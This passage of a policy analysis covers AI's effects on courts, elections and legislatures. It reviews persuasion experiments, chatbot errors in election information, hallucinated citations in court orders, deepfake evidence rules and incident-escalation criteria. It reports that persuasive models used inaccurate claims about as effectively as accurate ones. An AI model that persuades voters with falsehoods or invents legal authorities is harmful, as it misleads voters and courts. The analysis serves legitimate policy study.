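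Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that the whole argument compares AI with institutions as they ought to be. He asks "relative to what?" in his abstract, which Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reprints. Many people who write court papers with AI could not have hired a lawyer, and without AI's imperfect help they would have none. In the clogged-court case, some of the 9,000 motions presumably come from people with good claims who would otherwise have filed nothing, and hearing them is also part of the court's function.

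Others reply that institutions adapt. Horwitz notes that newspapers moved from typewriters and typesetting machines to computers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* treats AI as the latest in a line of social technologies, such as markets and bureaucracies, that ease some problems and worsen others. Hartzog and Silbey answer that institutions adapt because experienced people inside them notice problems and argue about them, and that AI displaces those people. Law schools could build their own databases because they still had staff who knew how. But this answer applies only where AI has displaced enough of those people to prevent adaptation, and Hartzog and Silbey give no example of a court or legislature where that has happened.

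Survival is a poor test of whether an institution still works. In *Saving Academics from Themselves*, Munger expects universities to survive AI, though perhaps in a form that people dislike. A court could likewise keep its building, judges and budget but fail to decide cases in time.

Hartzog and Silbey describe plausible ways an institution could decay, but they do not show that AI will destroy institutions. In some of their examples, the AI failed rather than working as intended, as with a Food and Drug Administration system that reportedly invented studies. Their leading example is the federal Department of Government Efficiency, which they accuse of replacing human expertise with AI. But its officials had chosen to cut agencies, and an agency became dysfunctional in the legal sense only if it stopped doing something a statute still required.

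In an interview on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026) discussed the case for AI tools built for particular institutions instead of general-purpose ones. If such tools would do less damage, the damage depends on design and use, which regulators can change.

### Harm that never becomes an incident

Slow decay is also hard to report, because reporting rules usually start from an event. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, built a test for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, and then ran ten incidents through it. An assessor works through eight criteria in order:

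1. **Causation:** whether AI was a cause of the incident.
2. **Scope:** whether an existing legal exclusion applies, such as one for military use.
3. **Immediate escalation:** whether a model helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone stole its weights, or its developer lost control of it. Any of these is enough, even before harm occurs.
4. **Pattern:** whether the incident shares a root cause with others in a set period. If so, the assessor treats them as one cluster.
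5. **Severity:** whether a recognized kind of harm has reached level 4 on a five-level scale.
6. **Spread:** whether containing the harm requires international coordination.
7. **Irreversibility:** whether permanent damage in one country affects others.
8. **Near miss:** whether a narrowly avoided incident reveals a weakness that exists elsewhere.

The test can escalate an incident, issue a lower-level alert or discard it. It escalated five of the ten incidents: a cyber-espionage campaign, a flood of sexualized deepfakes, psychological harm from chatbots and two Russian influence operations. Two others produced alerts, and three were discarded. The test discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and the use of AI to select military targets because of the scope exclusion. It discarded OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities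 about a user who later carried out a school shooting because AI had not caused the attack. Discarding an incident is not always a mistake, but the ricin case is worrying because it shows that a test that begins with causation can drop a possible weapons plot before anyone has finished investigating it.

The deepfakes show that "single incident" wording misses harm that accumulates across many images. At the peak, users of the chatbot Grok were making about 6,700 sexualized images an hour of people who had not consented. Gomez and colleagues judged that one image might rate level 2 or 3, while millions together reached level 4 or 5. Only the pattern criterion let an assessor consider the images together, and SB 53 has no equivalent criterion.

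In the clogged court, too, no single motion does serious harm. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to combine related incidents that share a root cause. Under a similar rule for AI, the 9,000 motions could count as one cluster, with the models' tendency to invent cases as the root cause.

Clustering the incidents still required judgment. Under the scale's numerical descriptions, the deepfakes and the psychological harm each rated level 3 in several categories but did not reach level 4 in any, and the scale had no rule for combining categories. Gomez and colleagues also chose the incidents and applied their own test, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. A spoiled county election would probably not escalate, because containing it would not require another country's help. A state could borrow the pattern criterion, but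 it would need a different test of severity.

Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing conditions" for harms that do not form a cluster. These harms are continuous and mild in each instance, but they affect a large population and have no clear beginning, end or single incident. They cite OpenAI's disclosure that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. They also include the gradual erosion of reliable information, which closely matches the slow-decline case. A rule triggered by the mere presence of harm cannot handle such a condition, because it would be triggered either constantly or never.

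An alternative is to monitor the rate of harm and act when it leaves an agreed range. Financial firms expect some fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. The Bank of England's rules require firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable. For AI, regulators and developers would first agree on categories of harm so that different companies' figures were comparable. They would then measure continuously instead of relying on occasional studies, and only then set the levels that trigger a report. A trigger could be a sudden spike, a sustained rise or the crossing of a fixed limit.

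Gomez and colleagues admit that too few AI incidents have been recorded to establish normal rates, and that developers hold most of the data on conversations. Courts and election offices are in a better position, because they can count their own filings, hearings and rejected registrations. A court could discover that its missed deadlines had doubled without asking an AI company for data, although it could not conclude from that alone that AI was responsible. The baseline also needs care, because if officials recalculated the normal range every year, a court that became 5 percent slower annually might never leave it.

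### A working definition

Institutional dysfunction occurs when a public body fails to perform a specific function that the law assigns to it. The failure must fall outside a range set in advance and last long enough that the body misses a legal deadline or the function becomes useless to the people who depend on it. Degree and duration can be measured in numbers other than deaths and dollars. The European financial rules, for example, include thresholds for disruptions that affect more than 10 percent of users and for those that last longer than 24 hours.

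The table applies the definition to the six test cases.

| Case | Function | Failure | Duration | Dysfunction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wrong date | Hold the vote on the legal date | None | None | No |
| 2. Altered roll | Keep an accurate list of eligible voters | 30,000 wrong entries | Through election day | Yes |
| 3. Clogged court | Hear cases within legal deadlines | Missed deadlines | Up to three months | Yes, if the number is outside the normal range |
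| 4. Invented constituents | Debate and vote on bills | None | None | No |
| 5. Slow decline | Count votes accurately | None | None | No |
| 6. Riot | Count and certify by the deadline | Counting stops | Depends on the damage | Only if officials lose ballots or certify late |

An election with an altered voter roll has stopped working even if the fault lasts only a few days, because a correction after election day is useless to a voter. A slow decline in trust while the counts stay accurate is a separate kind of harm. If invented constituents deceive three legislators, the legislature is still working, because it debates the bill and holds a valid vote. If thousands of people stay home because they were given the wrong election date, every polling place still opens on Tuesday as the law requires, so a statute that protected only the working of public bodies would not help them.

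## Election interference and the measured effect of AI on votes

Someone could use AI to interfere in an election by giving voters the wrong date, attacking voting systems, or influencing which candidate people choose. Most experiments so far have studied influence on the choice of candidate, which is the form of interference hardest to distinguish from ordinary politics.

### Machinery, instructions and choices

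Voting machinery includes registration databases, voting machines and the systems officials use to count ballots, so altering a voter roll is an attack on it. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, lists AI systems that carry out increasingly complex hacks among the risks to elections, but there is little public evidence of such attacks on election offices. PBS News' *Why a surge of election-related websites could spell rising cyber threats* (2026) reports that the security company Check Point found about 1,300 new web addresses containing "election" in January 2026 and 2,957 containing "vote". Criminals can use such addresses to imitate election offices, but campaigns and civic groups also register them for honest purposes, and the counts do not show whether anyone used AI.

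In January 2024, automated calls imitating President Joe Biden's voice were meant to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire's primary (Fortune, 2024). Such a call can keep a Biden supporter who believes it from voting without changing that person's political opinions.

Attempts to influence voters range from false news stories to chatbots that argue for a candidate. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their articles. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an effort to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Some of those outlets published them.

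### Where lawful campaigning ends

Many campaigns now use AI openly. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes Ace Parsi, a Democratic congressional candidate in West Virginia who calls himself "personally pretty against AI" but had chatbots text voters before the 2026 midterms. Campaigns load the chatbots with approved material and can use them to hold thousands of conversations a day. Some chatbots only record what voters care about, while others are meant to change voters' minds.

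Campaigns are meant to change minds, so the size of an effect does not show whether it was improper. Using a chatbot to win 10,000 votes with accurate arguments is successful campaigning, while a robocall that gives a false election date is attempted interference even if it changes no votes.

Deceptive advertising is harder to classify, and its legality can depend on when it runs. Texas bans political deepfakes only in the 30 days before an election, so an ad that would be a crime in late October can be lawful in June. In mid-2026, months before the ban period began, the group Citizens for Sanity was running AI-made ads that gained about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. (An impression is one appearance on a screen, so one person can account for several.) The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a separate bill to require disclosure in political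 ads that use AI passed the state House but stalled in the Senate.

Federal rules are also incomplete. The Federal Communications Commission responded to the fake Biden calls by making AI-generated voice calls illegal. But no federal law covers the use of AI in elections as a whole, according to *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), an account of a conference of researchers and policy experts.

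### How much a conversation changes opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest persuasion experiments. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with 19 AI models about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In the treatment group, the researchers had told the model to argue for a particular position. They compared this group's final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

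Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved average agreement by 8.3 points, while those told to rely on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. These are points on a scale, not percentages of people who changed sides. An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved from 30 to 40 and still disagreed, or that one person in five moved from 30 to 80 and nobody else moved. One month after participants talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the original effect remained.

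A model's training affected its persuasiveness more than its size did. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for xAI's Grok 3, although the researchers estimated that the latter two took several times as much computing power to train. By the same estimates, GPT-4o falls below the computing threshold for a frontier model, and the other two exceed it. The researchers also raised the effect of a small open model, trained with less than a hundredth of the threshold, from about 6 points to 9 by using a second model to choose its most persuasive replies. If legislators added persuasion to SB 53 or the RAISE Act without changing the threshold, the laws would not cover some models that are as persuasive as the ones they do cover.

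Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested arguments about real candidates in a study published in *Nature* the same month. According to Nature Asia's press release on the paper, *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025), 2,306 Americans stated how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 election, then talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported one of them. The researchers chose the chatbot's side at random. The effects were strongest on people who had opposed the chatbot's candidate.

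Accounts of the American result conflict. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reported that Harris voters moved almost four points toward Trump, and Trump voters about 2.3 points toward Harris. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that likely Trump voters made the larger shift, moving 3.9 points toward Harris. They are probably right, because the pro-Harris chatbot also led a larger share of people to switch sides. According to a news report quoted in Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters*, one in 21 people switched to Harris after talking with the pro-Harris chatbot, while one in 35 switched to Trump after talking with the pro-Trump one.

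The effects were larger outside the United States, perhaps because Americans' opinions of Trump and Harris were unusually fixed. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opponents by roughly 10 points before the countries' 2025 elections, and about one in ten participants reported changing their voting intention. When the American participants were surveyed again a month later, the effects were weaker but still detectable.

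### Comparisons with people and advertisements

Campaigns already employ people to persuade voters, so the added danger from AI depends partly on how much more persuasive it is than they are. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with paid canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than the canvassers did.

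Much of AI's advantage came from the speed and length of its replies. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, its advantage over debaters with extra coaching disappeared. Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones.

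In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A conversation in January would therefore probably have little effect on a vote in November, unless the voter had more of them.

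*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that chatbots outperformed standard campaign ads across 19,145 participants. The comparison favors chatbots, though, because the video ads in the first experiment ran for 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbot conversations could last more than eight minutes. A campaign can also show a short video to millions of people who would never agree to a chatbot conversation.

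Opinions also do not reliably predict what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask people to sign real petitions. Conversations with the models raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, but the models and methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, which suggests that AI might influence an election by getting supporters to vote as well as by converting opponents. Signing a petition online takes much less effort than voting, so these percentages cannot be applied directly to turnout.

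A chatbot may inform voters without changing their party allegiance. Macdonald (2026) describes three experiments in which nearly 2,900 voters under 35 with no party affiliation used a chatbot that discussed their policy priorities. The participants learned a lot, but the researchers found no effect on whether they affiliated with a party.

### What a survey experiment cannot show

Researchers pay people to take part in these experiments, so a participant who would delete a campaign's text message may stay in a conversation with the AI for nine minutes. In the American candidate experiment, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. This might have made them more resistant than people who do not know, so paid experiments do not always exaggerate the AI's persuasive effect.

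The candidate experiments also measured stated intentions rather than ballots. Each participant talked to only one chatbot, with no reply from an opposing campaign's chatbot. In a real election, both sides can use the same technology, and some of their effects will cancel out. Experiments can show that a conversation changes the average participant's answer, but not how many voters would have that conversation or whether the change would last through the rest of the campaign.

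Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used an AI assistant to text voters it had identified as undecided. More than 1.1 million people received messages and just over 10,000 (a little under 1 percent) replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Taylor won easily, but her victory doesn't show whether the assistant helped, because the group did not text a random sample and compare it with voters who got no messages.

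### How many votes could change?

Suppose a campaign has AI text 1 million voters in a state where its candidate would otherwise lose by 2,000 votes. One percent of them, or 10,000 people, hold a real conversation with it. Five percent of those people switch from the opponent, close to the one in 21 who switched to Harris. The election is a month away, and 40 percent of the switchers keep their new preference until then, in line with the one-month result in *Science*. The number of switched votes is:

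1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 200

Each voter who switches takes a vote from the opponent and gives one to the candidate, so the gap narrows by 400 and the candidate loses by 1,600. Only the share of voters who hold a conversation changes in the table.

| Share who converse | People in conversations | Switched votes on election day | Change in the margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 20 | 40 | Loses by 1,960 |
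| 1% | 10,000 | 200 | 400 | Loses by 1,600 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | Tie |
| 10% | 100,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | Wins by 2,000 |

The result ranges from almost no effect to a different winner, and the Wisconsin figures are only a rough guide to which row is realistic. Some of the 10,000 people who replied there may have sent a single word, which would put the true share below 1 percent. But hundreds of millions of people already talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so a company that built a political bias into one of those chatbots would not have to persuade anyone to answer a text.

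The other inputs are uncertain too. The 5 percent comes from paid participants and may include people who would have changed their minds anyway, and the 40 percent comes from opinions about British policy. If the opposing campaign used a similar chatbot, the net change could be close to zero. A margin of 2,000 votes is tiny in a statewide race, so persuasion at the rates seen so far is unlikely to decide an election unless it is already very close.

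False instructions could change the margin by a similar amount with far fewer messages, if enough people believed them. In the wrong-date case, 200,000 voters receive the call. If 2 percent believe it and miss the election, 4,000 votes are lost. If the caller chose areas where three-quarters of voters support one candidate, that candidate loses 3,000 votes and her opponent loses 1,000, which changes the margin by 2,000. The 2 percent is an invented figure, and the persuasion experiments cannot be used to estimate the real one because they did not test false voting instructions.

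### AI in elections from 2024 to 2026

Records of AI use in the 2024 elections show less deception than many people had feared. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, examined 78 cases that *WIRED* had collected from elections around the world and found no intent to deceive in half of them. In the 2025 race for mayor of New York City, Andrew Cuomo drew criticism for AI-made ads about his opponent, Zohran Mamdani. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites that race and growing evidence that such ads may backfire.

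By October 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). More than 70 percent of them did not disclose their use of AI. A later count, which Nieman Lab reported in November, put the midterm total at $187 million.

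Some of the ads were plainly deceptive, including one that depicted Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America". But the totals also include ads in which AI only replaced stock footage, so they do not measure deception or effects on votes. They probably undercount AI use, since the project's researchers cannot always detect it.

Chatbots' answers to voters' questions are easier to check. In 2024, expert testers rated about half of the answers they received as inaccurate, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. Tests in 2026 mostly found better results, but they vary widely:

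- The consulting firm Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots and AI search tools for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, puts the total at 151,872 answers across 63 races. In October, 13.9 percent of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent contained errors that could mislead a voter, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of an NPR story.
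- Kevin Greene of Princeton found that most answers about the time, place and manner of voting, and about eligibility, were accurate 92 to 95 percent of the time. Accuracy was lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese.
- *The Washington Post* asked six chatbots for voter guides to addresses in every US county. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, found frequent errors in more than 3,000 guides, including a Missouri Senate race that did not exist.
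- Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, reported on a September study in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated.

Much of the variation probably comes from what the testers asked and what they counted as an error. A complete voter guide can contain many more errors than an answer about polling hours, and an incomplete answer may still be true. Error rates also differ by chatbot. In the Dewey Square test, Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had found comparable results on the ordinary website, according to the original NPR story, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead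 voters* (McQue, 2026).

It is unclear how many voters saw these errors. Bode and Groome cite a Pew Research Center survey in which 8 percent of US adults reported using a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If each of those adults had asked one question about how to vote, and 5.9 percent of the answers were potentially misleading, about one US adult in 200 would have received such an answer. Some would have checked it elsewhere or already known the right answer. Other surveys found much wider use. In one by the National Conference on Citizenship, two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information.

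An unintentional wrong answer is hard to call interference, since the definition requires improper action. But a voter who misses a deadline because of it is no better off than one who was deliberately deceived.

### The objection that AI has never decided an election

Despite several years of warnings, nobody has shown that AI changed the winner of any election, so one can reasonably conclude that the effects are small. The calculation above partly supports this conclusion, because few people seem to have held long political conversations with a campaign's AI, and most elections are not close enough for a few hundred votes to matter.

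But the lack of proof also reflects missing data. Ballots are secret, so researchers cannot connect a conversation to a vote. AI companies hold the records of conversations and social media companies know who saw which posts, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires anyone to report election interference as such. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes declining cooperation before the midterms between the federal government and its state and industry partners.

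Research on the midterms is at an early stage. The conference Bode and Groome described in their November 19 account took place days before the vote, so its speakers could not have measured any effect on the results. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that a team studying chatbots' answers said it was too early to draw definitive conclusions about accuracy or systematic bias.

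Missing data is not evidence of a large effect either. At most, the evidence supports the conclusion that AI has probably changed few votes through persuasion so far. If it did tip a very close race, that might go undetected.

False instructions would be easier to study than persuasion because American states record who voted but not for whom. If investigators obtained the list of 200,000 people who received the wrong-date call, they could estimate how many it kept from voting by comparing their turnout with that of similar voters who did not receive the call.

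## False filings, evidence and constituents in courts and legislatures

Harm to courts is easier to study than harm to elections because judges sign their decisions and clerks record every filing. Legislatures and agencies also keep the letters they receive, but they seldom check who wrote them.

False or excessive material is merely a nuisance if staff notice it and discard it easily. It burdens the institution when dealing with it takes time or money from other work. The institution fails at its function when the material leads it to a wrong decision, or delays a decision until it is too late to be useful. One failure that an appeal can correct does not make a court dysfunctional in the sense defined earlier.

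### Invented authorities

American judges decide cases partly by following earlier decisions, which lawyers cite in their filings. A language model can cite a decision that does not exist, giving a plausible case name, court and year. This error is known as a hallucination. If neither the other side nor the court checks the citation, the judge may apply a rule that no court ever adopted.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the best-known record of AI hallucinations in legal filings. In late November 2026, his database contained 2,334 cases from around the world (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). It consists mainly of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin notes that the full number of fake citations is necessarily larger.

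The count rose steeply and may now be falling. Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, gives American totals of 11 for 2023, 37 for 2024, 524 for 2025 and 668 for 2026 up to late July. But the worldwide count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools. He told Robert that there were not "that many cases, all things considered".

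Part of the decline may only reflect errors that are harder to notice. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law. A clerk can discover in a minute that a case does not exist, but must read a real case to discover that it does not support the lawyer's point. Models can also invent facts. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a brief containing police testimony that ChatGPT had made up.

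Many courts punish lawyers who file such material. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analyzed the database in October and found 587 American entries involving lawyers, 116 of which recorded a professional sanction. The median monetary penalty or fee award was $3,000, and the largest was about $110,000. Amir (2026) reports that this June a judge removed the lawyers on both sides of a case after discovering that all of them had used AI.

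Sanctions probably do not explain the recent decline. A federal court in New York fined two lawyers $5,000 in a widely publicized case in June 2023, and the American count then grew almost fiftyfold in two years. By Langham's figures, about 19 percent of the 2025 cases led to a monetary sanction, compared with 9 percent in the first seven months of 2026, so the count began to fall while monetary sanctions were becoming less common. Sanctions may still have made individual lawyers more careful, but they have less force against people who represent themselves and have no license to lose. Self-represented people account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries that Vaquill counted.

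In most known cases, the court caught the error before relying on it, so the result was a nuisance or extra work. That work can matter in a busy court. A federal judge in Laredo, Texas, wrote that there were "scant resources to spare ferreting out erroneous AI citations", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. Nobody has added up the hours that judges and clerks spend checking for these errors.

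### Orders that relied on invented material

Courts sometimes fail to catch invented cases. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, explains that judges in many American state courts commonly ask one side's lawyer to draft an order, then sign it. An invented case in the lawyer's brief can end up in the ruling this way.

A Georgia trial court relied on two fictitious cases when it refused to reopen a divorce. The wife had argued that her husband had not tried hard enough to find her before notifying her of the divorce through a published notice. Writing for the state's Court of Appeals in *Shahid v. Esaam*, Watkins (2025) noted that the trial court's order appeared to come from the husband's lawyer, who had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing. The lawyer's brief on appeal contained 15 citations, 11 of them invented or irrelevant. The appeals court canceled the order, required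 a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500, the most the law allowed. It suspected that AI had produced the citations, but made no finding about who or what had put them into the order.

AI's role is clearer in a murder case that reached Georgia's Supreme Court. Hannah Payne, who is serving life plus 13 years, had asked for a new trial. In September 2025 the trial court denied her request in an order that a prosecutor had largely drafted. According to the opinion in FindLaw's *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*, the prosecutor admitted using AI and failing to check its citations, several of which were to nonexistent cases. In May 2026 the Supreme Court canceled the order, barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and told the trial judge to issue a new order drafted by neither side. The justices complained that the misconduct had "sidetracked" them from deciding Payne's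 appeal. Her conviction still stands, but she has had to wait longer for a decision.

In 2025, two federal judges, Henry Wingate of Mississippi and Julien Neals of New Jersey, issued faulty orders that they later admitted their staff had used AI to draft. The orders misquoted state law, named people who had nothing to do with the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Both judges withdrew the orders after the parties pointed out the errors, as ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports. Wingate now requires a second person to review every draft, and his staff must attach a printed copy of each case cited. Neals has banned his clerks and interns from drafting opinions with AI.

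In each of these four cases, a court issued a ruling based partly on things that did not exist, which is more serious than nuisance or expense. The usual means of correction worked each time, so the cases do not establish that any court has become dysfunctional. But correction depended on a party who noticed the problem and could act on it. The wife in the Georgia divorce needed the appeals court's permission to appeal, and about 20 months passed between her petition and its decision, though the invented cases caused only part of that delay. Someone without a lawyer might not have checked the citations. The known cases are those somebody checked, so they can't be used to estimate how many other orders contain invented law.

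An uncorrected order can also mislead later courts. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes how legal research databases now mark invented authorities that appear in real decisions. Without such a mark, a lawyer who saw an invented case cited in a real ruling would have some reason to think the case existed.

### Fabricated evidence

Courts are used to disputes about forged documents, but AI lets almost anyone make a convincing recording of something that never happened. Under the federal rules, someone who offers a recording as evidence must first authenticate it, but the standard is low. The judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find that the recording is what the person says it is, and the jury then decides whether to believe it.

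That arrangement assumes that people can tell genuine recordings from synthetic ones, or at least recognize when they cannot. Three researchers at Florida State University question this assumption in an article summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026). The AI developers OpenAI and Meta have also warned rule-making officials about AI-made evidence, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (2026).

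Few cases of deepfakes in court are known so far. Only 15 respondents to a Federal Judicial Center survey of federal judges reported having dealt with a deepfake issue, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules. Forgers may rarely use deepfakes in court, or courts may rarely detect them.

One case suggests that the second explanation is possible. A confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material, and a person in Texas faced federal charges for something that had never happened. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, found no sign in the public record that a forensic examination had exposed the fabrication. It was revealed in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstructing justice. Nobody has established that AI made the material. The case shows that fabricated recordings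 can lead to criminal charges, but not that AI has made this more common.

Deepfakes can also harm a court when the evidence is real, because a party can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Lawyers call this the "liar's dividend". *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes guidance that Canadian judges should weigh such claims against the other evidence. In one Ontario case, the court accepted that deepfakes exist and are improving, but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

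### Where the proposed evidence rules stand

American rule-makers have been studying two changes, neither of which is close to taking effect.

The first is Rule 707, which concerns evidence that everyone agrees an AI system produced, such as a facial-recognition match. A human expert witness must show that their methods are reliable. Rule 707 would apply the same standard when a party presents an AI system's conclusion without an expert. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, believes the existing rules are mostly adequate for AI, including AI forgeries, but he agrees there is a gap here. In his example, from Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

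The public could comment on proposed Rule 707 from August 2025 to February 2026. Some groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that prosecutors were already using AI evidence without experts. Others said there was no problem yet to solve, and most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" evidence was too broad. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules redrafted the rule but decided not to advance it. The new draft would usually require an expert to explain how the AI system works. In June the committee's parent body agreed to send the proposal back for more study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that any version is more than three years from taking effect.

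The second proposal, Rule 901(c), concerns deepfakes. It has two steps:

1. The party who calls an item a deepfake must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone fabricated it with generative AI.
2. The party offering the item must then convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

The first step is meant to stop lawyers from challenging every video just because deepfakes exist. A defendant who knows that a recording is false but cannot pay for a forensic examination could find this step difficult. The committee is keeping the draft ready in case courts start to need it. The committee planned to consult technical experts on both rules in the fall, but Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving toward shelving the project.

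Delaying a new rule is defensible while so few judges have encountered a deepfake. But rule-making takes years, and if AI forgeries became common, courts would have to handle them under the current low standard until a new rule was adopted.

### More filings than staff can check

A court can also fail because it receives too much material, even if all of it is honest. The best data come from two studies of people who file civil cases in federal court without a lawyer, both of which exclude prisoners' petitions. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million filings from fiscal years 2008 to 2025. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) used similar records and also looked at dockets, which list everything the parties and the judge file in a case.

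| Measure | Before generative AI | Since | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases filed by plaintiffs without lawyers | 11.3% | 16.9% | Cohen-Sasson |
| Filings per quarter by plaintiffs without lawyers | 4,152 | 6,423 | Cohen-Sasson |
| Filings per quarter by plaintiffs with lawyers | 31,654 | 30,637 | Cohen-Sasson |
| Docket entries in the first 180 days of a case without a lawyer on one or both sides | 16.9 | 23.3 (mid-2025) | Shah and Levy |

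Self-represented cases generated 158 percent more early docket entries per court in mid-2025 than before generative AI, because there were more of these cases and more activity in each one. Each entry is a motion, response, order or hearing that may need someone's attention. Entries per case also rose 23 percent in cases with lawyers on both sides.

AI probably contributed to the increase, but neither study proves it. The share of self-represented cases had been stable for about two decades before ChatGPT, then rose mostly in simpler kinds of case, where drafting a complaint is much of the work. It barely changed in areas such as patent law. Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints, including some by lawyers. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022, but 10.5 percent of those from 2025 and 18 percent from early 2026.

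In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts says that rising consumer debt may also bring people to court without lawyers. Self-represented filings grew by nearly 13 percent between 2007 and 2013, around the time of the Great Recession. That is a fair point, but the recent increase is much larger, with 41,490 such filings in fiscal year 2025, 79 percent above the average for 2005 to 2022.

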